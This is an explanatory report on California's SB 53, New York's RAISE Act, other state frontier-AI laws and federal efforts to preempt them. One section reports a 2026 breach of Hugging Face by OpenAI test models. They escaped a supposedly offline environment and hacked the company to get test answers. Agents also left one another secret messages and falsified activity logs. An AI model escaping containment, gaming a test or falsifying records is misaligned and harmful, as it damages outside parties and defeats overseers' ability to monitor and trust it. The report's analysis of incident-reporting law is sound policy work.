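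All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's first public report on incidents, with company names removed, is due in 2027.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. Other employees get no new protection from these rules, but California's general whistleblower law still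 applies to them.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. For a company with billions in revenue, the bad publicity would probably cost more than the fine.

### Who supported it and who objected

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53. In a letter to the Assembly committee, it argued that federal rules would be better but that AI would keep advancing in the meantime. It preferred disclosure to the technical mandates of SB 1047, and warned that without a law, competition might push companies to cut back their safety programs. The last argument is the strongest, because a company that spends money on testing is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. Anthropic also had little to lose, since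 it already published most of what the bill required.

On August 11, 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 as enacted includes a small part of this proposal. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's incident reports, but only if that standard is at least substantially equivalent.

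The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. They argued that a revenue threshold misses small companies with dangerous models, and cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek. This objection was well founded, since the working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. But the obvious remedy, imposing full duties on small developers, would create the burden that the threshold was meant to avoid. The groups also wanted 60 days to correct violations, and feared that hackers would target the confidential summaries. Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, attacked a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the bill no longer used. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objected to the burden on AI companies and to the growing number of state AI laws, according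 to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

Other critics thought the law too weak. Transformer judged that without audits it was "more 'trust' than 'verify'", because exposing a broken promise would depend largely on a company insider. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* made a similar complaint about the late amendments. The working group's leaders were more positive, writing in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (2025) that the law "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

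### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, whom an industry-funded super PAC later targeted. Like SB 53, the bill required developers to publish a safety protocol and report incidents. It also barred them from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. A ban of this kind was the main idea of SB 1047. SB 53 doesn't include one, so a company that discloses a danger and follows its own framework can still release the model.

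New York seemed likely to have a stronger law than California until December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the RAISE Act with language from SB 53. When Newsom signed SB 53 that autumn, San Francisco Public Press wrote that the New York bill may have better withstood the companies' lobbying. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December on condition that legislators pass an agreed set of changes, called a chapter amendment, the next year. New York governors often sign bills this way. The chapter amendment became law on March 27, 2026.

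The amended RAISE Act takes most of its definitions and duties from California's law and no longer bars the release of unreasonably risky models. The sponsors kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. California has no equivalent, since its Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

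| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed, June 2025 | RAISE as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main coverage | Models above 10^26 operations; developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
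| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general sues | Attorney general | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general sues |

Legislators in several other states proposed frontier AI bills in 2025. Michigan's HB 4668 and Illinois's HB 3506 would have required safety protocols and independent audits, but neither passed that year. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The audits start in 2028, two years before the audits that California legislators removed from SB 53 would have started.

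### A disputed framework

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The release lacked extra safeguards against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging their work. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI's framework required those safeguards for a model with that capability.

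OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, and it did not think this model could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

The dispute shows a problem with letting companies write their own rules, which is that a company can benefit from ambiguity in its framework because ambiguity makes the framework harder to enforce. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but that exception does not cover a failure to follow the framework. A court could therefore reject OpenAI's reading even if the company sincerely held it. Nobody outside the company had settled the question by August, when Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told a hearing it was "unclear to date if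 anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one it had not released. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any person telling them to.

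Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the breach with the four kinds of critical safety incident in the law:

1. **Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.** Nobody was hurt, so this does not apply.
2. **Harm from a catastrophic risk.** This requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach came nowhere near either.
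3. **Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.** OpenAI arguably did lose control, but again nobody was hurt.
4. **A model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** This needs no injury. But it must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the fourth could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the testing condition was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill and had not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. They found the last condition the hardest to meet, because the damage was limited and far from mass casualties.

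The evidence of deception later grew stronger. In late August the research groups METR and Redwood Research, which had limited access from OpenAI, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. About 700 agents had joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Falsifying logs is hard to describe as anything but deception, and the dispute is now mainly about whether the breach showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. There is a reasonable case that it did, because the models carried out a real cyberattack without human direction, which is one of the dangers SB 53 lists. It is much less certain that they could have caused harm on the scale the law requires.

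The state took the narrower view. At the August 10 hearing, before METR and Redwood published their findings, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

The July 2025 draft would probably have required a report of the breach, because it counted a loss of control that damaged property and its deception clause did not require any increase in catastrophic risk. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the breach too. Its audits might also have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing, though an audit once a year could easily have missed them.

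Even a mandatory report would have contained little, because SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena argue that states should require reports of model theft and loss of control before anyone is hurt, and give officials the power to demand details. Otherwise, a state must know how serious an incident was before it can require the information needed to determine that.

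SB 53 may still apply to the breach because a framework must cover risks from internal use, and a company that breaks its own framework violates the law even if it has no incident to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the breach.

### Calls for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI publicly called for a stronger SB 53, a year after it had asked Newsom for a way to avoid the state's requirements. Newsom's office replied to critics that the law was "designed to be updated". But the law requires an annual review only of its definitions of a frontier model and its developers, not of which incidents companies must report.

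Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 10, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy. By that standard, the law worked poorly in the Hugging Face breach, because the public learned about the breach from OpenAI and Hugging Face and from researchers OpenAI chose to let in. Those researchers had agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

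California released recommendations on November 18. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes them as next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight". Mandatory standards would be a large change from SB 53, which lets each developer choose its own, and the legislature would have to pass them.

New York has opened a registration portal for large frontier developers, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it will apply to the same narrow set of events. Arnold and Llerena note that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, so another breach like the one at Hugging Face might go unreported in all three states.

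## Who tried to stop state AI laws, and how far did they get?

While states were passing these laws, large AI companies, the Trump administration and Republican leaders in Congress tried to replace them with a single national rule through a budget bill, a defense bill, an executive order and campaign spending. By December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws.

### The case for one national rule

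Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing in May 2025, in answer to Senator Ted Cruz, that he could hardly see how his company would comply with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Cruz, a Texas Republican, chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and became the main sponsor of preemption in the Senate. President Trump made a similar argument in his December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He also argued that a patchwork of state rules is hardest on startups, that some state laws push "ideological bias" into models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

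Supporters also cite competition with China. In a letter published by Rep. Gabe Evans's office, House members warned the Commerce Department that the United States risked "ceding future economic growth and global AI dominance" to the Chinese Communist Party.

The argument about borders is the strongest. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so California's rules can shape a product for people who can't vote there. The complaint about 50 sets of rules is weaker for frontier models so far, because New York copied most of SB 53. Where the two laws differ, a company can obey both by following the stricter rule, such as the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Small firms have more to fear from laws like Colorado's than from SB 53, which mostly binds the largest developers. The China argument depends on how much state laws slow American developers, and few of the 2025 laws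 bind developers.

### The states' answer

State officials replied that Congress had no rule to replace theirs. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said on the Senate floor that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes, while the states had acted. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the proposed ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level."

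Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who spent five years at Google, pointed to how fast technology changes, calling a decade "a lifetime in technology," according to Pluribus News. Dan Knodl, a Republican legislator in Wisconsin, argued in the same meeting that states are laboratories and Congress can learn from their work.

This answer is persuasive against a ban on state AI laws that puts no federal rule in their place, but much less so against a federal law that sets real duties. Many of the same officials would accept such a law. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

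### The ten-year moratorium

On May 13, 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. The full House passed the bill later that month. With limited exceptions, the moratorium would have barred state and local governments from enforcing, though not from passing, any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text quoted by the law firm DLA Piper.

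Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, listed the laws at risk in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. They included:

- Colorado's 2024 act and California's AI Transparency Act
- the right to opt out of automated profiling, which 17 states' privacy laws provide
- bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and several cities
- state rules on buying and using commercial AI in government
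- laws that let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

The moratorium exempted criminal penalties. It also exempted laws that apply to everyone regardless of whether they use AI, and laws that promote AI development, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and had reason to read it broadly, but her summary lists some laws, such as those against digital replicas of performers, as only possibly covered.

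Republicans were using budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget out of such bills, and a plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, Cruz's June 5 version therefore made compliance with the moratorium a condition of funding from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version.

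Cruz and the committee's Democrats disagreed about how much money a state would have risked by keeping its AI laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund, and Reuters described it that way in a story carried by Insurance Journal (2025). The Democrats replied in a Senate Commerce Committee (2025) release that the text put the program's full $42 billion at stake. If only the $500 million was at stake, a large state like California could have turned down its share and kept its laws, but few states could have afforded to give up their share of the $42 billion.

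### Republican opposition and the collapse of a deal

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to congressional leaders on June 27. They supported the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but they objected that the moratorium would suspend state protections for ten years while waiting for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. They also objected that Congress was doing this without a proper public debate. They cited Arkansas's laws on likenesses and sexual images and Utah's rule that businesses disclose their use of AI.

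Sanders overstated the danger when she told Adams (2025), in *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*, that states could not wait ten years to ban AI child pornography. The exemption for criminal penalties would have let states keep prosecuting people for it. But the exemption would not have covered civil claims or most of the other laws the governors mentioned.

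Forty state attorneys general also opposed the moratorium, which would have stopped their own offices from enforcing AI laws. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators worried about their states' broadband grants.

Over the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws, including child safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Critics pointed out that a law could still lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On the night of June 30, Blackburn abandoned the deal, citing problems with its language, and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on July 1 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Amendment 2814 to Senate Amendment 2360*, 2025).

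That tally greatly overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to strike the provision after Blackburn withdrew her support, and the only senator who voted to keep it, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed the bill as a whole. Two days earlier, Blackburn had been willing to accept a five-year version. Cruz said that it would have "passed easily" with her support, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement." Republican leaders also needed to save the tax bill that contained the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had said she would vote against the bill if the moratorium stayed in, and the House passed the final version by only 218 to 214. The vote does show that nobody wanted to defend this particular moratorium after the deal collapsed. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep working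 for preemption.

### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, with Trump's support. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so members often attach measures that might not pass alone. Sanders, Greene and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected again. On November 26, a group of lawmakers wrote to the leaders of both chambers to oppose the defense bill provision and a leaked draft executive order (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Congressional leaders left preemption out of the final bill.

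Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones, and agencies to consider withholding grants from states that had them. It also gave tasks to the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission, and called for a proposed federal law that would preempt state AI laws, though not those on child safety, most data center matters, or states' own use of AI.

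The order could not void state laws on its own. Federal preemption requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized an agency to make. A president can tell federal agencies how to use the powers they have but cannot give them new ones, and the order requires agencies to stay within "applicable law." Companies therefore still had to comply with state AI laws, as the law firm Butzel advised its clients in *Department of Commerce Report on State Artificial Intelligence Laws*.

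### What the order had produced by December 2026

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). The department has since supported xAI in two lawsuits the company filed. One challenged Colorado's 2024 act, which the state replaced before any court ruled on it. The other challenges a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Constantin reported in August that a federal judge was considering whether to block the ban (*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). The target was awkward for the administration because the Republican governors had defended laws against sexual deepfakes.

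The order suggests that the task force argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on the treatment of pigs even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. (A second Justice Department task force, described by Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and has a different job.)

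The Commerce Department's list was due on March 11, 2026. It had not appeared by April 24, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and the Wilson Center's review in August mentions only a process for identifying laws. Two other parts of the order depend on the list. The FCC must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days after Commerce publishes the list, and the broadband penalty applies only to states whose laws are on it.

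The penalty applies to the BEAD money left after states have paid to build networks. About $20 billion was on hold in June (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). States were still waiting on September 30 to hear how they could use all of it (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Uncertainty can pressure a state even without a formal penalty. Advocacy groups in California urged the state to refuse $1.4 billion in broadband funding, fearing that accepting it would preempt state regulations (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026).

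The FTC voted 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement followed a theory set out in the order, that federal law preempts a state law requiring developers to alter a model's truthful output, because doing so would deceive customers, which federal law forbids. The proposal's example was Colorado's 2024 act, which Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. A more basic weakness is that the act required reasonable care against unlawful discrimination, which a company could often provide without making a model produce false output. A policy statement also only explains how an agency reads the law, and courts can disagree. EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law.

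The proposed federal law became a four-page framework, which the White House published on March 20. In it, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would leave states their powers over child protection, zoning and procurement. Axios described the framework as more a list of priorities than a plan.

The administration may have had more influence informally. Axios reported that White House officials were calling legislators in Republican states to change bills they disliked. Even so, Levy (2026) writes in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that states were regulating AI more six months after the order than before it. The new bills were narrower than the broad laws of earlier years, but Levy attributes that to governors who had vetoed or derailed those laws.

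### Political money

Supporters of preemption also tried to change who sits in Congress and the state legislatures, mainly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate their spending with them.

The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, according to campaign filings, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. Some of the network's spending is harder to trace. It routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according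 to an Intercept analysis summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

Meta created its own super PACs for state elections in 2025. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California covers the company's home state, and the American Technology Excellence Project works in others. State races are a sensible target for a company worried about state laws, and they are usually much cheaper than races for Congress.

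A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections, though the gift may free other donors' money for campaign advertising.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

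Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for Congress in the state's 12th District in 2026. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge analyzed federal filings and found a somewhat lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which was over 40% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

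Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of AI regulation. It also doesn't show that the attack on Bores worked, because the side supporting him spent more.

Both networks then cut back. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent mostly on candidates in safe seats, who would probably have won anyway. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. But Democrats won control of both chambers that night (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), so many of those Republicans might have lost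 even without any AI money in the race.

### Preemption in Congress

The main federal bill changed a great deal during 2026. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered a federal rule in exchange, which would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

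The bill they introduced, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States could still regulate deployers, protect minors and enforce laws that apply to everyone, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains.

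On November 19, after the election, Trahan published a revised version with "floor preemption," under which a federal law replaces weaker state laws and leaves more protective ones in force. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. If a state law had a shorter deadline but covered fewer incidents, it would be harder to decide which law was more protective. A floor would also not give companies the single rulebook Altman asked for, because each state could still set stricter rules.

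Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act were two other major proposals on frontier AI before Congress by December. As of December 4, 2026, none of the three was law and none would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Democrats take over the House in January, when any bill that has not passed must start again. They could pass a federal minimum standard that states could exceed, but Trump, who has asked for a national standard that overrides state laws, could veto it.
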